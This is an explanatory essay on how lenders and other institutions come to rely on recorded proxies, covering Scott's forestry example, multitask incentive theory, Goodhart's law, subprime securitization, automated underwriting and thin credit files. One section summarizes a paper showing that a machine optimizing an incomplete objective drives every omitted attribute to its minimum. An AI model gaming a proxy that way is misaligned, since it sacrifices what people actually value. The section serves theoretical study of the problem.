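# How decision systems reward recorded proxies and lose informal knowledge

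## Why decisions come to rest on records, and what optimization does to the rest

Lenders, aid agencies, land offices and employers routinely make decisions about people nobody in the organization has met. They base these decisions on records such as repayment histories, deeds, survey returns and test scores. Historians and political scientists have studied what officials overlook when they work from files. Economists, and lately computer scientists, have studied what people do once they learn which entries in the file bring a reward. Both lines of research start from the problem that decision makers can seldom measure what they care about, and people respond to whatever is measured instead.

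### A trader asks for a loan

A woman who sells vegetables in a town market asks a bank for a loan to open a second stall. The bank wants to know her repayment capacity, meaning her ability to repay from income without selling assets or borrowing again, but no one can observe this directly. The stallholders around her know that she opens early, gives honest weight, and kept paying her supplier through a bad season, all of which bear on her repayment capacity. This is informal knowledge, which people have from local experience and acquaintance but have not put into a standard record. Her bank statements and loan records are legible, meaning they are in a standard form that a distant decision maker can read and compare across thousands of applicants. If the bank bases its decision on her number of on-time repayments, that number is a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of what the bank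 wants to know.

Economists draw a related distinction between hard and soft information. Hard information can be reduced to numbers and passed from one person to the next without loss. A credit score, for example, means the same thing in the branch and at head office. Soft information depends on who gathered it. A loan officer who has bought onions from an applicant for three years may judge her reliable, and may be right, but once he writes "reliable" on a form, his superior has only the word to go on. This is one reason firms with long chains of command tend to favour numbers.

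A bank with a single branch can rely on that officer's judgment, but a bank with four hundred branches can't tell which officers are shrewd and which are favoring their relatives. Records solve this problem, and they also let strangers deal with one another. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, describe how nineteenth-century markets turned grain, lumber and meat into abstract grades that merchants could trade at scale. They add that grain buyers used their power to define those grades against the farmers who sold to them, so a standard record can be convenient without being neutral. Standard records may also put the trader at a disadvantage. If she has never borrowed, she has a thin file, a credit record with too few entries to support a reliable score. The bank won't consider what the stallholders know about her, and it may turn her down or ask for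 collateral, which is property it can take if she fails to repay.

### Scott's forest

The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word "legible" this sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about why large schemes of improvement fail. His leading example is German scientific forestry, which the economist Paul Seabright retells in his review of the book for the London Review of Books. In the eighteenth century, forest owners began mapping their woods to learn what was in them, partly from scientific curiosity but mostly for profit. The woods were tangled and irregular, which made them hard to map and to fell. Over time the foresters uprooted more and more of the old growth and replanted trees in straight lines, where they were easy to count and cut.

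Foresters first described the forest in terms of what they wanted from it, then remade it to fit the description. The new plantations earned the state more money, at least for a while, but they lost qualities no one had been counting, such as resistance to certain diseases, and ecological trouble followed. Seabright fairly complains that Scott never settles whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. The blog essay *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) points to Scott's account of a worse outcome in Southeast Asia, where foresters applied the same principles and ecological destruction followed.

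The planners lacked what Scott calls metis, a Greek word he uses for practical local knowledge, such as the stallholders' sense of who will repay. People acquire it through "long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks", and it lets them adjust as conditions change. He contrasts it with techne, knowledge that an engineer can state completely as rules and propositions, such as a lending formula. Scott used "high modernism" to mean the conviction that planners could redesign all of social life with techne, and he thought this conviction was most dangerous when a strong state held it and society was too weak to object.

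### What changes when a model does the sorting

Scott wrote about officials who used maps and registers. Farrell and Fourcade ask how much of his argument applies to machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data and uses them to classify new cases. They first point out that bureaucracies and machine learning systems both sort people into classes and distribute opportunities by class, and that organizations use both to make social life manageable from a distance. Farrell and Fourcade call the newer arrangement "high-tech modernism".

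Machine learning discards far less information than a nineteenth-century office did. The office had a few crude headings, while Netflix places its viewers in more than two thousand "microcommunities". Each choice of film can move a viewer to a different group or even, in principle, change the groups themselves. A lender can do something similar with alternative data, meaning records other than past loans. Farrell and Fourcade mention the average battery level of an applicant's phone as a signal of repayment, which no clerk would have thought to ask the vegetable trader about.

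Farrell and Fourcade put more weight on a second difference, which is whether people know how they have been classified. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that people react when they learn how an institution has classified them. Some grow into the description, others dispute it, and officials may revise the category in response. People can't knowingly react to a category that is hidden from them. In American credit, for example, lenders openly used race, sex and marital status until the 1970s, and "redlined" poor and mainly Black neighbourhoods. Redlining was ugly, but anyone could see it on a map and organize against it. Individual risk scores became widespread after lawmakers had banned discrimination by category, and a person with a low score has no obvious group to organize with. Learned models that draw on hundreds of weak signals make classifications even harder to challenge, and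 Farrell and Fourcade argue that racial disparities persist in these models but are less visible.

The essay is an interpretation based on illustrations, and it does not measure how often people fail to contest a score they would once have fought. Opacity makes a rule hard to appeal against, but it also makes the rule hard to game. A trader who does not know that battery level counts will not change how she charges her phone. How long opacity protects a rule from gaming depends on how well people guess what counts.

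Richer data do not remove the original difficulty either, since a lender who counts two hundred things about an applicant still leaves out everything else. It is less clear whether the newest systems can take in some metis. In *High Modernism made our world*, an essay written in the week after Scott's death, Henry Farrell notes that a large language model simplifies the text it learns from but is nothing like a rule. He calls such models powerful but incomprehensible, neither techne nor metis, and treats their effect on Scott's problem as an open question.

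### Ten hours and one rewarded activity

Besides losing information, a decision rule causes trouble when people change their behaviour in response to it. A lender counts some attributes of a borrower and leaves others out, and borrowers learn or guess which ones count. Because their time and attention are limited, they tend to make room for the activities that count by cutting back on those that earn no credit. Economists use the term "strategic response" for a change of behaviour made to obtain a better decision from a known or guessed rule, and it need not involve dishonesty.

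Suppose the trader has 10 hours to divide. She spends *a* hours on recorded activity, such as putting every sale through her bank account and filing receipts, and *b* hours on unrecorded activity, such as choosing produce carefully and looking after regular customers. Let the true value of her work be √a + √b. The square roots give each activity diminishing returns, so the first hour does more good than the tenth. An extra hour adds roughly 1/(2√a) if she spends it on recorded activity and 1/(2√b) if she spends it on unrecorded activity. Her work is most valuable when these two amounts are equal, which happens at 5 hours each and gives a value of about 4.47.

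Now suppose the lender rewards only the recorded part, √a. She moves all 10 hours there, doubling the recorded hours. The proxy rises 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, but true value falls 29%, from 4.47 to 3.16.

| Recorded hours (a) | Unrecorded hours (b) | Proxy (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
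| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A trader who has neglected her books, spending two hours on them and eight on unrecorded activity, becomes a better trader as the reward moves her towards five hours on each. The proxy and the value rise together during this shift, so a lender who evaluated the scheme early would be right to report success. Beyond five hours on the books, the proxy keeps rising while the value falls, slowly at first. Nearly two thirds of the total damage comes when she moves her last hour of unrecorded activity to the books.

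The example also assumes that she cares only about the score, whereas real traders depend on their customers for income. If she keeps the full value of her work and the lender's reward doubles what recorded work is worth to her, she maximizes 2√a + √b by choosing a = 8 and b = 2. True value then falls by only 5%. The harm a proxy does therefore depends heavily on how large the reward is relative to her other reasons for doing the job well.

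### Two general results

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the theory for employment. A principal hires an agent who divides effort among several tasks. The principal sees only noisy measurements of some of them and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. In older models with a single task, the only argument against a high α was that it made the agent's pay depend more on luck. With several tasks, α also affects how the agent divides effort among them. Their running example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested basics at the expense of curiosity and clear writing. The paper mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating.

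Write B₁ for the benefit of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ for the same on the unmeasured one. C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of unmeasured effort climbs as the teacher supplies more of it, and C₁₂ the amount by which extra work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one harder to supply. When the second task cannot be measured at all, the best rate of reward is proportional to

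B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂.

If the two tasks compete for the same energy, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should shrink, in some cases to nothing. If they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should grow, because paying for the measured task also encourages work on the other. For example, a market trader's account book shows her which vegetables spoil before they sell, so keeping records helps her trade. Rewarding records therefore does harm only when record-keeping crowds out something valuable.

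Their sharpest result concerns a building contractor working on someone's home, where the owner can measure timely completion but not courtesy or attention to detail. The best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for timely completion, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This follows from three conditions: the contractor divides a single pool of attention between the measured and unmeasured parts of the job, and the burden depends only on the total; the job is worthless to the owner if the unmeasured part gets no attention; and the contractor will do a certain amount of decent work without a bonus. The last condition is easy to overlook, but without it the owner would get nothing for a flat fee.

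Holmstrom and Milgrom use the theory to explain why completion bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and rare in home remodelling. They also cite studies of electronics firms in which the difficulty of measuring each salesperson's results best predicted that a firm would employ its own sales force instead of using independent agents. This evidence fits the theory, but it was assembled after the fact. A lender's position also differs from that of these buyers and firms, because a lender selects applicants and does not pay them by the unit. The theory's account of where people direct their effort still applies to lending, but its advice on pay applies less surely.

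In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine what happens when a machine optimizes an incomplete objective for as long as it can. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are scarce, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Their first theorem, which applies exactly to the trader, shows that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

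Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this alone need not be a disaster, because the neglected attributes might matter little. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss grows without limit, whatever method the machine uses and whichever attributes the objective includes. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. Diminishing returns, like those in the trader's square roots, help satisfy the first condition. The second fails for her because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours on customers, so her loss stops at 29%. A household's debts or the condition of a soil can keep getting worse for much longer.

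They also prove that two remedies work. The first is to make the optimizer hold every unmentioned attribute where it started, so that gains in the proxy are real gains. The second is to revise the objective at intervals, each time rewarding the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. This guarantees improvement as long as the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the revisions. A lender using the second remedy would find the trader at 8 and 2, switch the reward to customer care, and stop when she reached 5 and 5. But the lender would have to know that she was at 8 and 2. In the model, the person who revises the objective sees the full state of the world at every step, including the attributes that the objective leaves out. In practice, the lender would need someone with informal knowledge of those attributes.

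It is uncertain how far such theorems apply. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020. The meta-review praised the paper's formalization but raised a concern about its relevance to current real-world settings. The optimizer in the model pursues only the proxy, which people rarely do. Still, recent papers continue to make the link with the older economics. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) both relate poorly specified machine objectives to the principal-agent problem, and the second cites Holmstrom and Milgrom for it.

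### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. It concerns the lender's knowledge, while the results above concern the trader's effort. The same arithmetic shows the difference.

Suppose traders with different amounts of time and energy all divide their hours evenly between recorded and unrecorded work before any lender takes an interest. A trader with 6 recorded hours then also has 6 unrecorded ones, and her true value is 4.90. Every trader's value is exactly twice the proxy, so a lender who discovers this has an excellent predictor. The lender then announces the rule, and everyone moves all their hours into recorded work. A trader with 6 recorded hours now has only 6 hours in total, and her true value is 2.45. The lender's formula was accurate on all the past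 data, but it now overstates every applicant's value by a factor of two.

In this version the ranking still holds, because whoever has more hours still records more. It fails when only some people know the rule. A trader with 6 hours who knows the rule records all 6, while a trader with 10 hours who doesn't know it records 5. The lender then prefers the first trader, whose value is 2.45, to the second, whose value is 4.47, because the score now partly measures whether a trader knows how it works.

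The law describes a tendency, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates four mechanisms behind it. The tendency has exceptions. Making a measure a target does little harm when the measured activity is itself the goal, or when the only way to raise the measure is to improve what it stands for.

### Seabright's objection, and what a defender of Scott can answer

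Seabright opens his review with the story of a wealthy couple who bought land in the Languedoc, in southern France, in the early 1970s, with no experience of wine-making. Two professors, an oenologist and a geologist, advised them that great wine owed nothing to inscrutable tradition and could come from hard work and close attention to the science. Critics compared their first declared vintage with Château Lafite. Seabright says that when he begins telling this story, no one expects it to end well. He thinks Scott's book appeals to the same prejudice, because people like to hear that textbook knowledge has failed.

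Seabright separates two arguments in Scott's book. He finds it compelling that planners mistook visual neatness for success. But he considers the claim that all systematic plans built on simplification must fail either a truism (every plan disappoints its keenest supporters) or false. Scott treats the failures of Soviet collectivization and modern scientific agriculture as the same kind, though scientific agriculture has remarkable achievements to set against its environmental costs. Seabright is blunter about metis. Folk medicine discovered an early form of inoculation against smallpox, but folk wisdom in many poor countries also holds that a dirty, rusting sickle will do to cut an umbilical cord. Infant mortality fell because modern hygiene displaced ideas like that.

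A wider objection, strongest in credit and hiring, is that judgment by acquaintance works only for people who have acquaintances. The stallholders can vouch for a woman who has traded beside them for ten years, but not for one who arrived last month, and they may be unfair to one who belongs to the wrong family or undercuts their prices. A loan officer judges character best among people like himself. A legible record may be the only reference a newcomer can bring with her, and a lender who ignores it in favour of local opinion lets her competitors decide whether she gets the loan.

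A defender of Scott can concede much of this. *high modernism and expert knowledge* reads him as opposing authoritarian planning, not science, and as drawing the moderate conclusion that planners should attend to local knowledge, distrust total experiments, and let the people affected help design the policy. The vineyard is consistent with that position because its owners risked their own money on a single estate and could judge the wine directly in every vintage, without a proxy. Modern medicine also earned its authority by checking whether patients lived. Scott's foresters, however, judged a forest by the one product they had chosen to count, and the old forest was gone by the time its other qualities proved to matter.

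Defenders of informal knowledge can partly answer the charge that it favours insiders, because records can exclude people as thoroughly as neighbours do. Redlining relied on maps and categories, and the grain buyers' grades were also explicit. The objection that outsiders are excluded therefore concerns who controls the judgment, whatever form it takes. But this reply doesn't help a newcomer to the market who needs a loan and has only her papers to show.

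Scott's admirers admit that he had little to offer her. Farrell, one of them, finds Scott's critique far stronger than the alternative he offers. He notes that Scott himself grudgingly accepted how much of tolerable modern life depends on the abstractions of states and markets. Farrell writes that almost nobody, including most peasants, wants to return to a society run on peasant knowledge.

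## American mortgage lending when loans were made to be resold

In the early 1990s, employees called underwriters read most American mortgage applications and checked them against written guidelines. Many of the guidelines came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from lenders. Before the crash of 2007–08, software took over much of the underwriters' work, and lenders sold a growing share of their riskier loans to investors who never met the borrowers. The evidence supports different conclusions about these two changes, which people often conflate.

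### From the underwriter's desk to Loan Prospector

*Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reconstructs the older procedure from trade journals and mortgage data. Lenders based their rules on experience, such as the poor record of loans with small down payments. The guidelines typically capped debt payments at 36% of income, but underwriters had some discretion to go higher. Work piled up whenever interest rates fell and homeowners rushed to refinance. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), written by three Freddie Mac employees, reports that loans took two months on average to close in the boom of 1992–93.

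Freddie Mac released its Loan Prospector software in 1995. The company had studied past loans to learn which combinations of facts went with default, and the software applied the results using a formula that lenders could not see. For most applications it returned either "accept" or "caution", and an underwriter had to work through the "caution" files by hand. Fannie Mae's rival system at first only automated existing written rules. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users of the two systems, which let them separate the effect of new rules from the effect of speed.

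The new rules mattered more than the automation itself, which saved only about two days per loan. Loan Prospector accepted some applicants whose debt payments came to 72% of income, if they had offsetting strengths such as good credit or a large down payment. Lenders that adopted it made 17% more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. By 2023 about two thirds of new American mortgages went through one of the two systems.

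Subprime lenders, which served people with recent credit trouble, at first showed little interest in Fannie's and Freddie's underwriting software. *Automated Underwriting* (2006), a post on the law blog Credit Slips, reported that underwriters still typically handled the riskier grades of subprime loan by hand. The software is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause of what went wrong in the subprime market.

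### What a buyer of loans can see

A lender that keeps a mortgage collects the payments and bears the loss if the borrower defaults. In securitization, the lender sells the loan, an intermediary pools it with thousands of others, and investors buy claims on the payments. The investors judge the loans from a data file whose most important entries include the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio.

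FICO, the usual American credit score, mostly falls between 500 and 800. It ranks people by their chance of credit trouble, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years, and ignores income and assets. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. It roughly indicates wealth, since someone who can pay a third of the price up front probably has savings. The file does not show that the applicant's employer is about to lay people off, or that an appraiser inflated the value of the house. Facts like these are soft information, because a loan officer might discover them but could not easily prove them to a stranger.

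Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, explains why an officer in that position stops looking. His theory concerns a single firm, in which a branch manager can work to learn about a project but head office decides which projects to fund. If what she learns is soft, she cannot credibly pass it on, and head office decides without it. She foresees this, so she never gathers the information. A small-firm manager who makes the decision herself has good reason to gather it. Large hierarchies have the advantage only where the information is hard. Stein points out that when large banks buy small ones, lending to small businesses falls sharply, as the theory would predict.

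Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, applied the argument to lenders and investors. Suppose ten applicants have the same score and the same loan-to-value ratio, and two of them will default. Interviews would identify those two and cost $1,000 per applicant. Each default costs whoever holds the loan $20,000, and each loan sold earns the lender $2,000. A lender that keeps all its loans spends $10,000 on interviews and avoids $40,000 in losses. A lender that sells them all would spend the same $10,000 and also forgo $4,000 on the two loans it refused. Investors can't tell whether the interviews took place, so they pay the same price either way. If chance determines which loans sell, the interviews are profitable only when the lender expects to sell less than about 68% of its loans.

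Investors in the model expect lenders to skip the interviews, so they pay less for the loans. But the lower price gives no lender a reason to start interviewing again.

### A default model that stopped working

Rajan and colleagues tested this on a database that, by its vendor's estimate, covered over 90% of securitized subprime loans. They studied home-purchase loans issued from January 1997 to December 2006. Over those years the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

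Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together accounted for about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also narrowed, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and about 2.5% a year for higher scores. Both trends are consistent with loan officers having stopped using their own impressions to price loans for doubtful applicants.

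This evidence is indirect, because no one recorded the impressions. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan note that few lenders in the 1990s set rates by individual risk, so part of the change may reflect the spread of risk-based pricing. The narrowing gap in rates does count against another explanation, that cheap money from investors led lenders to knowingly take on riskier borrowers. Lenders who knew which borrowers were riskier would have charged them more, and the gap would have widened.

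Rajan and colleagues then built a default model like one that the rating agency Standard & Poor's used. It estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within 24 months from the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan, any penalty for early repayment, and whether the borrower had fully documented income and assets. The researchers fitted the model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans, and applied it to loans from 2001 to 2006, when lenders securitized about 70%. The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the shortfall grew. It predicted that about 6% of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did.

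House prices had not yet fallen when the two-year period for the 2004 loans ended, but their fall clearly contributed to later defaults. To allow for this, the researchers refitted the model each year on all earlier loans. They then included the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows how far predicted defaults still fell below actual defaults, in percentage points.

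| Year of loan | Fitted to 1997–2000 only | Refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The errors were largest for borrowers about whom a loan officer would have learned most by making enquiries. Among 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller when the borrower's credit score was 70 points higher, and about 9% larger when the loan-to-value ratio was ten points higher. From 2003 on, the model was also substantially less accurate for borrowers who had not fully documented their income and assets. When the researchers repeated the exercise entirely within the earlier period, predicting defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

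Economists call this kind of failure a Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship can break down when a change in incentives alters people's behaviour. It closely resembles Goodhart's law, but here it was lenders who responded strategically. The version that Rajan and colleagues published in 2015 says lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated high on the reported variables even when the unreported ones implied a worse borrower. The researchers also checked whether borrowers had been inflating their scores, which should then have dropped soon after the loan. But such drops were more common among people with high scores, whose defaults the model predicted best. Collecting more years of data would not have helped, because it would have mixed periods in which the same score meant different things.

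Later work weakens part of this case. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, studied mortgages of all kinds issued from 2004 to 2016. Default models, including machine-learning ones, quickly became inaccurate on later loans, even after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. They attribute this to shifts in how the facts on an application relate to later events that trigger default. A model can therefore fail even when lenders screen as carefully as before.

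Some of the errors may also have come from false entries in the file rather than missing ones. Herndon (2015) writes that all the major intermediaries systematically misrepresented the quality of loans to investors. The best evidence that soft information was lost is the pattern of the errors, which were small before resale grew rapidly and later concentrated where enquiries mattered most. But misreporting could produce much of the same pattern, since incomes that nobody checks are the easiest to inflate.

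### Loans on either side of 620

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) used a cleaner test in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* Borrowers with credit scores of 619 and 621 are practically the same risk, but investors followed a rule of thumb that made them readier to buy loans with scores of 620 or more. A lender could therefore expect to sell the second borrower's loan more easily. The researchers treated the threshold as a natural experiment, in which events outside people's control divide them into comparable groups almost at random.

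Loans to borrowers just above the line were easier to sell, and they defaulted roughly 10% to 25% more often than loans to borrowers just below it. If lenders had screened both groups with equal care, the loans above the line should have defaulted no more often. The difference appeared only among loans for which soft information mattered, and Keys and colleagues concluded that securitization had weakened subprime lenders' incentive to screen.

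In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman argue instead that lenders adopted the cutoff in response to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's underwriting guidelines. In the 1990s the two companies released research linking about half of all defaults to scores below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. A careful review costs about the same for every applicant but is worth more when the applicant is risky. Even a lender that meant to keep all its loans might therefore review files closely below some score and only lightly above it. Defaults would then jump at that score even if no loans were resold. In loan records, Bubb and Kaufman found that lenders changed their screening at such cutoffs even where the chance of securitization stayed the same.

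Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis wrongly pooled loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to low-documentation loans. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) described that reply and rejected it.

Both sides accept that lenders treated a score of 620 as a reason to look less closely at a borrower, and that borrowers just above that line defaulted more often than those just below it. Keys and colleagues can attribute the difference to resale only if the threshold changed nothing except how easily a loan would sell, and Bubb and Kaufman give good reason to doubt that. Their evidence shows that this threshold can't settle the question, but not that resale was harmless.

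### The case for the software

The argument so far assumes that underwriters' judgment was useful, and Freddie Mac's researchers were able to check. In 1995 the company bought nearly 1,000 loans through an affordable-housing programme. Human underwriters had assessed the loans in 1993 and 1994. The researchers later ran them through a reconstruction of the 1995 version of Loan Prospector and followed the borrowers' payments until mid-2001. Gates and colleagues report how often each group fell 90 days behind relative to the average for all the loans, which they set at 1.

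| Loan Prospector | Human underwriters | Share of loans | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |

Where the software and the underwriters disagreed, the software was right. The table also implies that the underwriters' ratings barely predicted who would pay. Borrowers they had rated "accept" fell behind at 1.03 times the average rate, and those rated "caution" at 0.96 times.

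This is a poor result for human judgment, even with two reasons for some caution. Freddie Mac was testing its own product, and the sample contains only loans that lenders made, so it leaves out any skill underwriters showed in turning away hopeless applicants.

The software also widened access. Freddie Mac's researchers ran applications from 2002 through successive versions of Loan Prospector. The 1995 version would have accepted about 52% of low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83%. The rate for other households rose from 70% to 90%, so the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 7. Lenders had adopted the software partly because a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had raised concern that underwriters treated minority applicants differently. Gates and colleagues cite earlier Freddie Mac research in which acceptance rose particularly for minority families.

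Some applicants gained little because, as Credit Slips pointed out, the systems ignored rent and utility payments and could not assess people with little credit history. Easier credit also raised house prices, which offset part of the gain in affordability. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that prices had risen an extra 3.9% by 2000 where the market share of early Loan Prospector lenders was 4.4 percentage points higher.

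Loan Prospector's success is compatible with the later failure of models for predicting subprime defaults. Freddie Mac tested the software on loans made before its public release, so lenders had had little chance to tailor those loans to it. Under those conditions, the software made better use of recorded facts than people did. The subprime models had to predict defaults on loans that lenders made knowing which facts investors would see.

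### Letting lenders adjust the machine's number

If software reads the file better and people can learn things that are not in it, a lender might do best to use both. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in *Machine + Man* with 428 firms that sold goods to other businesses on credit. The firms subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Many firms restricted how far their staff could depart from the recommended limit.

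On November 30, 2018, a randomly chosen half of the firms received an on-screen slider, with instructions to move the machine's recommended limit up or down to reflect their own expertise and private information. Their departures from the recommended limit grew 18% more than those of the other firms. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and did not extend more credit overall. Over the next two months, late payment in their portfolios fell 13% more than in the other firms'.

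Almost all of this gain came from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with accounts, the machine did just as well without help. Some of what suppliers knew about the obscure customers was plainly personal. One supplier's records include a customer's promise to pay eventually because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

Discretion made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Orders at the firms with the slider also grew by 68% more, so these firms may have accepted some late payment to win sales, whereas the machine only predicted who would pay on time.

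Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that private knowledge explains the results. The extra adjustments were concentrated on newer customers, whom suppliers had had the least time to get to know, and he suggests that the slider may have worked by drawing attention to the credit limit. Costello and colleagues respond that suppliers investigate new customers thoroughly at the start, when the machine has little payment history to use. Two months of results cannot settle the question, and their study did not test people against the machine.

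*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting, with 6.8% lower default rates. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones, the reverse of what a defender of soft information would have hoped.

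A Chinese lender to small businesses let an AI system decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the system could no longer charge risky borrowers enough and was refusing too many of them. An officer now meets each applicant online for about half an hour and can overrule the system, which draws on more than 20,000 variables.

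*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with what the AI's recommendations would have earned. The loan officers improved on the AI in 52% of cases, but on average they lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The AI had advised refusing 61% of these loans. The study covers only approved loans, so it does not count any losses the officers prevented by refusing bad ones.

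The officers did better when their notes recorded soft information, such as a borrower's place in a supply chain or the story behind a lawsuit. They did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, faced a complicated case, or decided in the half hour before dinner. How an employer asks officers to use the AI also seems to matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

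In July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly counting defaults in its officers' evaluations. Chen and colleagues found that soft information then added more to profit and personal ties did less damage, although complexity and fatigue did more. The officers now had a stake in whether borrowers repaid, which American mortgage lenders had given up when they sold their loans.

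## Scoring borrowers by bank-account, rent and web data

American mortgage lenders usually had a credit file to assess, whether a person or a program assessed it. But about 32 million American adults, one in eight, cannot get a conventional credit score. According to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), 7 million of them have no credit history and 25 million have a thin file. Most lenders require a score, so these people may be unable to get bank credit even if they pay their bills reliably. Lenders have therefore tried other records, from bank statements to the make of an applicant's phone.

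### Why a gap in the file looks like risk

A conventional credit file lists a person's loans and credit cards, the age of each account, how much of their available credit they are using, and whether they paid on time. It also lists collections, repossessions, foreclosures and bankruptcies. FICO calculates a score only if the file has an account at least six months old and a lender has reported on an account within the past six months. A person who has paid rent and electricity bills for twenty years without borrowing may therefore have no score, as may someone who paid off their only loan long ago.

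Past defaults give lenders one reason to treat a missing credit score as a warning. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied a German online furniture shop where 2.5% of orders from customers without a credit score ended in default, compared with 0.9% of orders from customers with one.

Thin files can also hurt people who are no riskier than anyone else. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, model a lender who combines an applicant's score with what she knows about applicants in general:

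estimate = (h × s + h₀ × μ) / (h + h₀)

Here s is the quality the score suggests, and μ is the average quality of applicants in the group. The weight h is the precision of the score, which falls as the score gets noisier. The weight h₀ is larger when applicants are more alike.

Suppose the average is 50, the lender approves anyone she estimates at 60 or above, and two applicants have scores that suggest 70. One has a thick file, so h is three times h₀ and the lender's estimate is 65. The other has a thin file, so h is half of h₀ and the estimate is about 57. She approves the first and refuses the second, although their scores are the same.

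Noise can also raise an applicant's estimate. If the score indicates 30, the estimate is 35 with the thick file and 43 with the thin one, so a lender with a cutoff of 40 would approve only the applicant with the thin file. In this model, noise reduces approvals when the cutoff is above the average for applicants. Minority and low-income Americans are in roughly that position when they apply for mortgages. Blattner and Nelson found that lenders approved about 35% of applicants in each group, compared with more than half of other applicants.

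### How much noisier the scores are

TransUnion, a large American credit bureau, supplied Blattner and Nelson with anonymized records on 50 million people for 2009–2017. The researchers linked these to property records and a marketing database, inferred minority status from names and addresses, and used the bureau's estimates of income. Because a rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on, they checked whether each applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. This let them test the score on people lenders had turned away, which was not possible in Freddie Mac's comparison of software and underwriters.

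They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

The scoring model could be causing the gap, since its designers fit it mostly to data on better-off white borrowers and may not give it data on group membership. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each file. They fitted a separate model to each group, then gave the groups equal weight in a single model. Neither change made a meaningful difference to the gap.

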